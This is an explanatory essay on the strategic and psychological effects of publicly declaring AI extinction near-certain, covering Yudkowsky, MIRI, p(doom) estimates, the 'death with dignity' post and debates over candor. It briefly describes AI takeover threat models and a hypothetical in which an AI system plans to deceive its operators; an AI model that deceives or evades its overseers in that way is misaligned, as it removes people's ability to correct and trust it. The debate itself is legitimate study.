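# The strategic and psychological costs of publicly declaring AI doom near-certain

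## What it means to declare AI doom near-certain, and who has done so

Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence say publicly that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. The best known of these pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Many of their critics are moderates, who think an AI catastrophe is a serious risk but far from certain. The critics dispute whether announcing near-certain doom helps. They think the message causes despair, puts off researchers and damages credibility with officials. The pessimists answer that people should say what they believe, and that alarm has won political attention.

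The likelihood of the catastrophe is a separate question, because publicizing a forecast can do harm or good whether or not the forecast is correct.

### The basic terms

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, and some AI companies openly plan to build it.

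*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the argument for near-certain doom. The argument starts from the fact that engineers grow modern AI by training it instead of writing it line by line, so they can neither read its goals nor set them precisely. The pessimists expect a superintelligence made this way to pursue strange goals that leave no place for humans, and to win any conflict with humans. They also expect no second try, because the first serious failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.

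A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and users of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate takes place. It reached general readers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and drew fresh attention in September 2026, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic spoke publicly about the risk of extinction. That month, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported a rise in questions about p(doom). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

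A stated probability of doom can be hard to interpret. "Doom" can mean that everyone dies, that AI takes control and some people live on, or that the future turns out far worse than it could have been. The time limit also varies, and people often don't state one. The same person may also give two estimates. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, gave more than 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20 percent as his all-things-considered view.

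Yudkowsky wishes people would stop using p(doom), which many believe he invented. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, that few are trained well enough in calibration to give a meaningful figure, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

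### Belief, number, slogan and policy

"Doomerism" is a mostly hostile label for near-certain pessimism about AI. It lumps together four things that a person can do separately: believe that catastrophe is nearly certain, estimate its probability, choose a slogan or emotional framing for that belief, and recommend drastic policy because of it.

Someone can believe doom is near-certain without assigning it a probability. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 calls an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspend frontier AI research, but gives no percentage. Yudkowsky also insists that he gave no absolute figure in his best-known statement of pessimism, an April 2022 post proposing that humanity aim for "death with dignity". He measured dignity in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so each doubling of the odds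 counts as one bit, whatever the starting odds. But he had also written loosely of doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", and TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) reported that he put the chance of survival at 0 percent.

People can also share the belief but dislike the slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the April 2022 post, grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival. It objects only to the mindset Yudkowsky recommends for pursuing that aim.

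People's views on policy have changed independently of their beliefs about doom, most visibly in Yudkowsky's case. During an online question session in September 2021, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), someone asked him about stirring up public fear of AI research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a broad range of human-level abilities.) He was already as gloomy as he would be later, but he opposed the idea, or nearly did. He doubted that fear would achieve more than a short delay and expected the public reaction to go wrong. Eighteen months later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes two things that had changed: the organisation had lost more of its hope in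 technical solutions, and the public and policymakers had received the arguments better than it expected.

MIRI's staff did not all agree on the message either. In a footnote to that update, staff member Lisa Thiergart supported pushing for effective regulation in the short term but disagreed with the overall priorities. She thought the debate needed technical, ideally empirical, arguments for government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies more than it needed philosophical ones for the public.

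These distinctions matter when tracing an effect to its cause. A student who gives up after hearing "99 percent" may be reacting to the number, but a legislator who backs away from a worldwide halt may be objecting to the proposal itself, and might have done the same if a moderate with a p(doom) of 15 percent had asked for it.

### Conditional and unconditional claims

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. The full thesis, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), adds more conditions. It says that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This leaves open the possibility of avoiding that outcome by not building it, by waiting, or by building it differently. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares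 as allowing that "the situation is not hopeless". Soares also speaks about the risk conditionally. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he began with the methods and the state of understanding under which someone might build it.

An unconditional claim of doom leaves no way to avoid it. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that "survival is unattainable". Kevin Roose's New York Times article *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) opens with their first meeting, when Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5 percent.

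The two kinds of claim can differ widely. Ignoring other ways AI might kill everyone, the unconditional probability of doom is the probability that someone builds a superintelligence under present conditions, multiplied by the probability that everyone dies if they do. Someone who puts the second probability at 95 percent and gives humanity an even chance of not building it arrives at 47.5 percent. To reach 99.5 percent, both probabilities must be at least that high, which leaves at most a 1 in 200 chance that humanity doesn't build it.

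A conditional prediction of doom can amount to an unconditional one if the speaker thinks the condition for avoiding it is unlikely enough to be met. MIRI comes close to this. Its formal position is that catastrophe is extremely likely without an international halt, but its strategy update also describes policy efforts of this kind as "very unlikely to save us", though less unlikely than any other plan MIRI knows of. Together, the two statements amount to something close to "we are going to die".

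*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends that people give two estimates of the probability of doom, one assuming superintelligence is built soon with present techniques and one taking everything into account. A commenter there reasonably objected that nobody will build superintelligence with exactly today's techniques, so the first estimate may greatly overstate the danger, and listeners will keep mistaking it for a forecast.

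Commentators also dispute how much certainty the book asserts. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a critical reviewer, holds that the book argues for a claim about the world (build it and everyone dies), not for the claim that readers should be more than 90 percent confident of it. The distinction is logically fair, but an ordinary reader who sees a flat "will die" will probably still take it as certainty. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who agrees with most of the book, would put "probably" before "dies".

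### The record from 2021 to 2025

Yudkowsky was talking about dignity before the post that made the idea famous. In the September 2021 session, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He could only suggest preparing for unforeseen luck, which in practice meant "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the course of events he thought most likely. MIRI published the transcript that November. The word also appears in the debates with other researchers that MIRI released around the same time and collected as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

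The "death with dignity" post followed on April 1, 2022, under a title that presented it as MIRI's new strategy. In June, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of what he considers the lethal difficulties, which he introduces as "reasons why AGI will kill you". Both were written for people who already followed the subject. The TIME article of March 2023 was for a wider audience, and according to MIRI it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Its central claim was conditional and, by Yudkowsky's standards, hedged. He called the death of everyone on Earth the "most likely result" of building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances. In his TED talk, he stated the condition more briefly, telling the audience that if people really attempted it, "we are all going to die."

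MIRI meanwhile changed its purpose again. Its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It spent some years building a community around existential risk, worked on the theoretical foundations of agents from 2013, and in 2017 began an engineering-heavy research programme that Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI began turning to policy and communication, a change it announced in January 2024, while continuing alignment research at a lower priority.

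MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, gave the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. MIRI wanted to reach policymakers first, then their advisers and the general public. It had heard and rejected advice to be more diplomatic, so the bluntness that critics complain of is deliberate. The change also carried some financial risk. At the end of 2024 MIRI had reserves of about $16 million, enough for just over two years, and did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for advocacy.

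*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, was the first book to make the case to a mass readership. It drew far more attention from politicians and the press than anything MIRI had published before.

### How many people hold this view

Few people declare AI doom near-certain, even among those who work on AI risk. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports median answers of 20 and 30 percent, and means of roughly 30 and 40 percent.

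Five of the respondents were MIRI researchers. In 2022, Bensinger disclosed that their answers to the second question were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. He wanted to correct the impression that everyone at MIRI thought success was almost impossible. Only two of the five answers were above 90 percent, even though MIRI is the organisation most closely identified with near-certainty. Bensinger warned that such a small sample might be skewed in either direction. The question also covered outcomes other than extinction, so the answers may overstate how likely the respondents thought extinction was. The figures are dated, since they predate ChatGPT.

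Individuals have also changed their estimates. In 2014 the Financial Times paraphrased Soares as giving a 5 percent chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose into double digits, after a conference where some of the leading figures in AI impressed him, and then fell again.

More recent public estimates run from below 1 percent to near-certainty. The table lists some of those at 10 percent or more.

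| Who | Estimate | Stated | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | October 2026 | Doom if someone creates superintelligence |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" |
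| Zvi Mowshowitz | 70% | September 2025 | Not specified |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 12% | August 2025 | Not specified |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project | 70–80% | April 2025 | Not specified |
| David Duvenaud, computer scientist at the University of Toronto | 85% | April 2025 | Not specified |
| Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | above 90% | April 2025 | Not specified |

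The estimates in this column should not be averaged, because they cover different events under different conditions, and people who volunteer a p(doom) are not a random sample. The table does show that the near-certain group extends beyond MIRI. Besides Tegmark, it includes Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, who said 90 percent or more in 2024, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99.9 percent or higher. The table also shows that people can be badly frightened and still give much lower estimates. Hubinger's figure made international news, and it is roughly a tenth of Yudkowsky's. The median estimate among AI researchers at large was lower still in a 2023 survey, at 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century.

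### The claimed effects

"Will some people be turned off? Maybe", Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, just before the book appeared. His critics have more than that in mind, and his allies claim benefits as well. The claims concern five things:

- Morale: people who accept the message may despair, burn out or do something desperate, though Yudkowsky meant "dignity" to keep them working.
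- Recruitment and research: a "miasma of generalized hopelessness", in the words of a commenter on MIRI's strategy update, may keep people from attempting hard problems in alignment, or the message may steer them from research into policy.
- The public: listeners may take the danger seriously, or they may tune out a threat about which they feel they can do nothing.
- Officials: blunt warnings may make drastic measures discussable, or they may cost the speakers their credibility, above all if alignment later seems to be going well.
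- AI development itself: alarm may slow it down or speed it up. Yudkowsky himself worried in 2021 that officials would turn public fear into a reason to build AGI before anyone else did.

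## The 2022 "death with dignity" post and the dispute over its framing

Yudkowsky's April 2022 post was partly an attempt to sustain morale. He thought alignment was failing and expected people who agreed with him to lose heart, so he offered them a different goal. Many readers who accepted his forecast, at least for the sake of argument, thought the new goal would make morale worse.

### The argument

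The post opens with a hypothetical story about why warnings won't help. Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, makes enough progress for someone at DeepMind to suspect that a system is planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't plan to deceive them. The evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind, so the project continues. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, Yudkowsky expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

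Yudkowsky pictured humanity's chance of survival as an S-shaped curve that rises as people make progress on the problem. A little progress raises the chance a lot in the middle of the curve but barely changes it near the bottom, where he placed humanity. Someone working there to improve the chance of survival may well stop, because it rounds to zero both before and after their work.

So he proposed, mainly for emotional purposes, the substitute goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. For example, he thought it more dignified if the managers of an AI project hear a serious warning and go ahead anyway than if nobody tried to produce one. A person can hope to achieve something like that even when survival looks unattainable.

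Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds of survival, so anyone who adds to it makes survival more likely. He admitted that with enough dignity humanity might survive, but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a few useful projects and a lot more bad news before humanity died out.

In much of the post, Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a clever scheme will work just because everyone is dead if it fails. He argued that people who make one convenient assumption go on to make others, usually without counting them. (Three independent assumptions that each have a one-in-five chance of being true have a 0.8 percent chance of all being true.) He also thought that schemes in an untested field do far worse than they look on paper, so one that appears to have a 40 percent chance of working has none in practice. He argued that desperate schemes take resources from better work and often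 do harm, and that if humanity does survive, it will be because some people kept an accurate picture of their situation and were ready when something went unexpectedly well. He ruled out both public panic and lying to keep people calm.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short reconstruction of the post, lists three things a demoralised person could change to regain motivation. They could change their psychology so that long odds no longer paralyse them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could change their beliefs and persuade themselves that some plan will probably work. Or they could change their goal, as Yudkowsky suggested. Changing a belief is risky because people draw inferences from what they believe, so one comforting falsehood leads to bad predictions elsewhere. A substitute goal can also lead to worse choices, but it doesn't distort the person's beliefs about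 the world.

### Which parts were a joke

The post's April 1 date and its ending both confused people. In the last exchange, an imagined reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters get that desperate.

Rob Bensinger posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He identified two jokes, the title and that final answer. He found the title comical because neither a low estimate of success nor a mental framing is a strategy. He said the rest was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views, with no more hyperbole than usual.

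Bensinger also addressed possible interpretations of the title. He said that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low and would plan accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, would require its staff to think in terms of dignity, or would refuse to become more hopeful if the situation improved.

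The "0%" wasn't literal either. One reader complained that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant something like 0.1 or 0.00000001. Bensinger took it to mean a chance too low to estimate well, and low enough that a lot of progress might still leave it below 10 percent. He added that he wouldn't have believed Yudkowsky if he had said one in a billion. That still leaves a wide range. Humanity would have to double its odds of survival between six and seven times to get from a 1 percent chance to an even one, and nearly seventeen times to get there from one in 100,000.

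One reader accepted the clarification but complained that Yudkowsky seemed to think almost every approach to alignment would fail, yet didn't want researchers to give up or simply come and work for MIRI. Some of them, the reader said, felt "hung out to dry". Bensinger replied by recommending that people think more clearly, resolve their major disagreements and try new approaches to alignment, especially ones that make AI systems easier to understand. He also wanted them to build teams that could exploit an unexpected advance.

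### What one bit of dignity is worth

One bit of dignity is a doubling of the odds of survival. It raises a 50 percent chance (odds of 1 to 1) to 66.7 percent (2 to 1), and a 1 percent chance (1 to 99) to just under 2 percent (2 to 99).

| Chance before | Chance after one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

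(Near zero, doubling the chance, as Yudkowsky loosely put it, is almost the same as doubling the odds. At 50 percent the two are very different, since doubling the chance would make survival certain.)

If a year of good work adds one bit of log odds whatever the current chance of survival, it raises that chance about 17 times as much at 50 percent as at 1 percent. Near-certainty of doom therefore lowers the return on effort. The drop doesn't show in log odds, because every row of the table counts as one bit. The measure was meant to work this way, but it leaves out information that someone needs when deciding how much of their life to give to the problem.

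Yudkowsky took that information into account in his own case. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and to some degree burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50 percent, and that he was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He explained that effort matters more where the curve is steeper, which is an argument from absolute probability rather than dignity.

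Even a lower return can be large. With about eight billion people alive, 0.98 percentage points is worth some 78 million lives in expectation, and 0.1 points is worth eight million. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a winter gathering, Speyer warns against relying on this kind of calculation when the odds are extremely small. Critics sometimes accuse people worried about AI of multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, and appeals to the value of survival have the same weakness if survival is the tiny probability. Speyer thinks the log scale helps more with feelings than with decisions. He compares it to how programmers handle underflow, where a computer rounds a very small number down to zero.

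Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose schemes the post had dismissed as having no chance, argued that log odds are also useful for reasons unrelated to morale. He disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the measure because it lets people with very different forecasts agree on how much a piece of work helps. If a major theoretical advance lowered his own estimate of doom from 20 to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98, Christiano would see ten times the benefit in percentage points, but the two gains would be nearly equal in bits, at about 1.2 and 1.0.

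He also sketched why this might happen. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some threshold *T*, and that the quality people will actually reach follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with centre *m* and spread *s*. The natural log odds of success are then (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Work that raises *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds whatever the value of *T*, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about *T* will give the work the same score. This result depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the pessimist would credit the same work with more bits than the optimist.

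### The lottery objection

One commenter on the post showed that maximising log odds can mean choosing a plan that gives humanity a lower overall chance of survival. In the example, one plan is a coin toss that leaves humanity with either a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance of survival, and the other gives a fixed 0.5 percent chance. The coin toss averages 0.55 percent, so anyone who only wants humanity to survive should choose it.

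Averaging the log odds gives a different answer. The two results of the coin toss are −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, equivalent to a fixed chance of about 0.32 percent. The flat 0.5 percent is higher, at −7.64 bits. Someone maximising expected log odds would therefore choose the flat chance, even though it makes humanity's overall chance of survival about a tenth lower than the coin toss would.

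The ranking also depends on when the coin lands. Someone who combines the two results first gets 0.55 percent, or −7.50 bits, and prefers the coin toss after all. This breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. A person who already faces the coin toss, and could find out how it landed, should also expect to lose 0.8 bits by looking. They might therefore avoid the facts, which conflicts with the framing's aim of keeping people living in reality.

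Someone defending the post answered with an analogy to gambling. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling their money, because a loss would end the game. They do better by staking a fraction each time and aiming for proportional growth. On this view, when survival is very unlikely, people should work for small gains in its log odds for now, though their long-run aim is still to raise the probability itself, and the emotional stance turns that aim into something they can pursue today.

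One objection to the gambling analogy was that anyone who expects to keep gaining log odds should already be more hopeful, because a consistent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. This objection applies less to Yudkowsky, who expected further bad news to cancel the gains.

How much this matters depends on how people use the measure. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so a person who works out the overall chance of survival under each plan and then converts it to bits will choose the same plan as if they had compared the probabilities directly. But if they average the bits a plan would earn in each possible situation, they may choose a plan with a lower overall chance of survival.

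Another commenter described how this could change real decisions. The same effort adds more to the chance of survival when that chance is near 50 percent, so a pessimist who might be wrong has reason to favour work that would help if they are wrong. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the chance of survival is 1 percent, and otherwise thinks it is 50 percent. One project would earn one bit of dignity only in the hopeful case, and another would earn one bit only in the grim case. The first adds 1.67 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, and the second adds 0.88. But the first earns an average of 0.1 bits and the second 0.9, so a person choosing by average dignity would pick the second, which improves the chance of survival by about half as much.

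Nobody in the discussion pointed to a researcher who had made such a choice, and Yudkowsky offered the framing mainly as a way to feel about the work. But people tend to do more of whatever feels like progress. The post's warnings against convenient assumptions also encourage that choice, since a reader could easily take work aimed at the hopeful case for wishful thinking.

### Rival framings

Readers argued mostly about the post's emotional effect. In the best-known reply, which began "Fuck. That. Noise.", the pseudonymous AI_WAIFU argued that whatever the odds, aiming to help humanity die with dignity amounts emotionally to giving up. He didn't expect to fight as hard for dignity as for a future he wanted, and if humanity did survive, he didn't want to look back and find that dignity had been his goal. He also predicted that the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism" instead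 of the determined effort Yudkowsky had in mind.

The commenter Vaniver answered with a story about someone who decides early in life to build a time machine. The prospects get worse every year, but the stakes seem too high to consider giving up, so they keep making plans that only work if time travel is possible. They would do better to accept the evidence and build something else, perhaps a flying car. Vaniver read the post as telling people where the battle line really is. The story is a fair warning against refusing to look at the odds, but AI_WAIFU hadn't disputed them, and his complaint was about which goal motivates him.

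Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, developed that complaint at greater length. He too assumed that humanity was probably doomed. He argued that gathering resources, training researchers and building good institutions make as much sense in a doomed world as in a hopeful one, because they put people in a position to use a lucky break. He saw no reason to be glum while doing them. He considered feelings distinct from beliefs, and thought a person could feel strong without believing the future is rosy.

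Turner's main objection was that a person who looks for dignified plans will find worse ones. He imagined someone whose mother is starving inside a locked vault that they will probably fail to open. They could search for plans that would look dignified, or for plans that get her out. He thought the second search would produce better plans even by the standard of dignity, and that a person can do it without forgetting how unlikely it is to succeed. He quoted an older essay by Yudkowsky on the difference between trying to win and trying to try. Someone who only wants to maximise the probability of success with the resources available can easily convince themselves that they already have.

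*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* in effect grants the point, comparing the change of goal to trying to try and defending it only as less damaging than false hope. Turner, then, was claiming that he could take the first of its three options, which is to keep the accurate belief and the original goal and stay motivated anyway. The reconstruction calls this ideal but says that history suggests it is really hard, and both claims could be true of different people.

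Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* took its alternative framing from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as though one of them will come. Players may be tempted to limit the damage instead, but that usually means losing slowly. Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name, and he too warned against betting on one unlikely scheme. He disliked the associations of "dying with dignity", since a web search for the phrase brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. It made him think of someone peaceful and resigned, whereas a player looking for outs is careful and still trying to win.

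The most common objection to Ladish was that nobody can list the outs for AI the way a card player can. People may mistake a hopeless plan for an out, or assume the few outs they can see are the only ones and ruin others they never noticed. One commenter added that if one of the outs is that things are less bad than they seem, sensible play is better than a gamble. Another imagined a hundred people getting in one another's way as each played to a different out. Ladish conceded that he didn't know of any outs, and said that in that case the job is to look for some. He worried more about people failing to look for good plans than about people carrying out dangerous ones. One critic replied that a damaging plan is much easier to devise than a successful one, so a few reckless readers could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

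One participant in that discussion defended the dignity framing, arguing that people can sense smaller differences in dignity than in the chance of survival. Two plans may both seem to leave that chance at zero, yet one may still look clearly more dignified, which gives people a reason to choose it. This helps only if the sense of dignity tracks the real odds, and nobody offered a way to check whether it does.

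Bensinger liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was worried about people losing sight of reality, while AI_WAIFU was worried about them losing motivation. Since minds differ, Bensinger advised people to try several framings and keep whichever works for them, and he wouldn't recommend "death with dignity" to everyone doing such work. Two solstice speeches suggest that even individual people had mixed reactions. The speaker in *Dying Outside Part 2* hates the framing and officially thinks humanity's chances are pretty good, but finds that the phrase clears the mind. Speyer thought about the idea for a while and still couldn't tell how much he endorsed it.

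All of this evidence is self-reported, mostly in comment threads that people chose to join. It supports Bensinger's claim that the phrase helps some people and hurts others, but it can't show which group is larger. His advice also suits a private habit of thought better than a public announcement, because people can drop a framing that doesn't work for them but can't choose whether they encounter a slogan that others have taken up. When a reader later objected to seeing "dignity" in MIRI's other writing, one commenter suggested that somebody explain how to make a web browser replace the word with something sillier.

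## The pessimists' case for saying what they believe

The pessimists offer moral, epistemic and strategic reasons why anyone who expects a catastrophe should say so in public. These reasons are independent, so someone who considers bluntness bad politics may still think it a duty. A person who dislikes "death with dignity" can also agree that pessimists should speak out.

### Hiding a belief as a form of deception

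Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) put the moral argument most harshly, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed a halt to AI development with investors, politicians and people working on AI safety, and complained that too many of them reasoned the same way. These people said they would welcome a halt to progress towards AGI but didn't expect one, and they feared that asking for it would make officials take them less seriously on proposals that might succeed. So they avoided outright lies but were tactical about what else they said.

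Leahy and Alfour argue that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leaves others with a false one is lying, whatever their intentions. They had in mind the belief that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, and that carrying on means more than a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. That threshold is far below near-certainty, so their argument applies to moderates as much as to pessimists.

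The case for candor is strongest when the listener has a decision to make. One commenter on the post had talked to a number of people in AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, and thought many of them promoted regulation by warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. In the commenter's view, they did fear this, but they feared an AI takeover more and didn't mention it because it sounded strange. An official who relies on such an adviser may never learn what the adviser considers the main danger.

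The commenter still wouldn't call that lying, since people in politics leave out plenty of what they believe. It would become a lie if someone asked the adviser directly and got an answer that understated the risk. Another commenter offered a test case from a Senate hearing, where a senator asked Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, what risk AGI posed. Matheny said he didn't know, then discussed measures he thought would make sense whether AGI was near or far. The commenter believed Matheny was more worried than this suggested, but someone else thought calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch. A charge of lying is hard to prove here because it depends on what a person privately believes.

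Alfour answered his critics in *On lies and liars*. He defines a lie as communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, and he admits that people can lie by accident. He allows lies to a murderer at the door and lies about one's private life. But he wants listeners to penalize habitual lying, because otherwise liars benefit from it.

This definition is too broad. A commenter on the first post imagined taking iron supplements once a week without mentioning it. People who met the commenter would wrongly assume that they took none, but nobody would call the silence dishonest. The commenter cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to say what is relevant. In *Honesty and Bad Faith* (summarised by the University of Maryland, 2026), the philosophers Nathan Robert Howard and Nick Laskowski argue that acting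 honestly means following the rules others trust you to follow in a given activity. On either account, the duty to speak depends on a person's role. The duty is strong for someone who advises a legislature about extinction, and much weaker for an engineer who never claimed to speak about it.

Leahy and Alfour also assumed that the people they accused shared their belief, but some didn't. Their main example of misleading talk was support for responsible scaling policies, which are a company's promises to meet certain safety conditions before it builds more powerful models. One critic of the post put the overall chance of doom at 35 percent. The critic's estimate was 25 percent if a presidential order paused scaling in 2024, 5 percent if a good regulator enforced something like those policies, and 3 percent if there were a full international halt of ten years or more. Someone with those estimates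 can promote scaling policies without hiding anything.

Another critic would gladly press a button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, but considered a general pause bad policy. The critic drew a comparison with climate change, saying that scientists had helped by warning that the danger was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. The moral argument can oblige people to say how dangerous they think AI is, but not to support a halt they think would fail.

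### Estimates that nobody can check

If researchers keep their estimates to themselves, nobody can point out the mistakes in them. Other people also have to guess what the researchers think and may guess badly, as many did about MIRI's staff before Bensinger disclosed their survey answers.

In the same discussion, Bensinger defended publishing high estimates of doom. A reader had complained that Yudkowsky's pessimism was causing confusion, and Bensinger suspected the reader of wanting a stricter standard for publishing high estimates than low ones. He argued that both are factual claims, and that an ideal reasoner would treat an optimist as sceptically as a pessimist. He was wary of any norm that might make people censor themselves because their views were worrying. The reader denied wanting such a norm and objected that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme estimate without explaining what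 had changed his mind. Bensinger pointed to the long debates that MIRI had published to make its reasoning clearer.

The equal standard is hard to dispute as a rule about evidence. The possibility of harm doesn't by itself justify holding back only high estimates. They distress people, but a low estimate that is wrong can also do harm by leading people to ignore a real danger.

Publishing an estimate doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it, though. MIRI says it wants to keep talking to technical audiences partly because they can scrutinize its claims and hold it to a high standard. One critic of its communications strategy thought MIRI had made this very difficult by rarely making new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. Someone replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as scientists can say something useful about the climate in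 2100 but can't predict the weather two months ahead. Another commenter answered that anyone who can forecast the climate of 2100 can usually also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070. That is a good answer, so pessimists who appeal to the value of correction should offer some predictions that others can check before the catastrophe.

One possible test is whether alignment goes better than the pessimists expect. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy feared that apparent progress over the next few years would destroy the organisation's credibility, even if the progress was illusory and most people couldn't tell. A supporter replied that MIRI should say what it thinks anyway. If it turns out to be wrong about alignment, the supporter argued, people should trust it less on other subjects too, and give more weight to whoever was right. That is fair if the progress is real, but it doesn't address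 the commenter's worry that MIRI could be right and still look wrong.

An honest person can also publish either of two estimates if, like Hinton, they have both a personal one and one adjusted for other people's views. Suppose four researchers each put the chance of doom at 10 percent on their own analysis, and a fifth puts it at 90. The average is 26 percent. If all five move halfway towards the average before they speak, four will say 18 percent and the fifth will say 58. Nobody outside the group can tell that one member's own analysis points to near-certain doom.

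Estimates that haven't been adjusted for other people's disagreement are more useful to colleagues who want to compare arguments, so a pessimist who publishes only an adjusted figure withholds information from them. The adjusted figure is usually a better guide for an official who has to act and can't judge the arguments. A pessimist who gives the public an unadjusted 90 percent as though it already allowed for disagreement claims too much. Saying which kind of estimate it is solves most of the problem, although headlines rarely include the explanation.

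### Why bluntness might work

In his April 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked openly about the danger, even though some listeners might panic. He had tried for some time to avoid causing panic but thought this had achieved little, and he no longer saw any plans that a panic could disrupt. He also thought that good people who lie lose the ability to coordinate, because nobody can rely on what they say. Supporters they had calmed with false hope would have no reason to believe them when a real opportunity came.

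MIRI's reasons are more practical. Legislators usually pass laws by compromise, and MIRI expects a compromise on superintelligence to be too weak to prevent extinction. It thinks policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that building such a system would kill everyone, including their own children. Plenty of other organisations already take a diplomatic approach, and MIRI says many of their staff share its view in private but water it down in public. It also believes audiences know when someone is manipulating them. MIRI accepts that officials may discount its views or stop inviting it in the short term, but expects its reputation for straight talk to matter more.

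Early signs encouraged the pessimists to say what they believed. At a US Senate forum on AI in 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom). MIRI's chief executive, who attended, wrote that the organisation wouldn't have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

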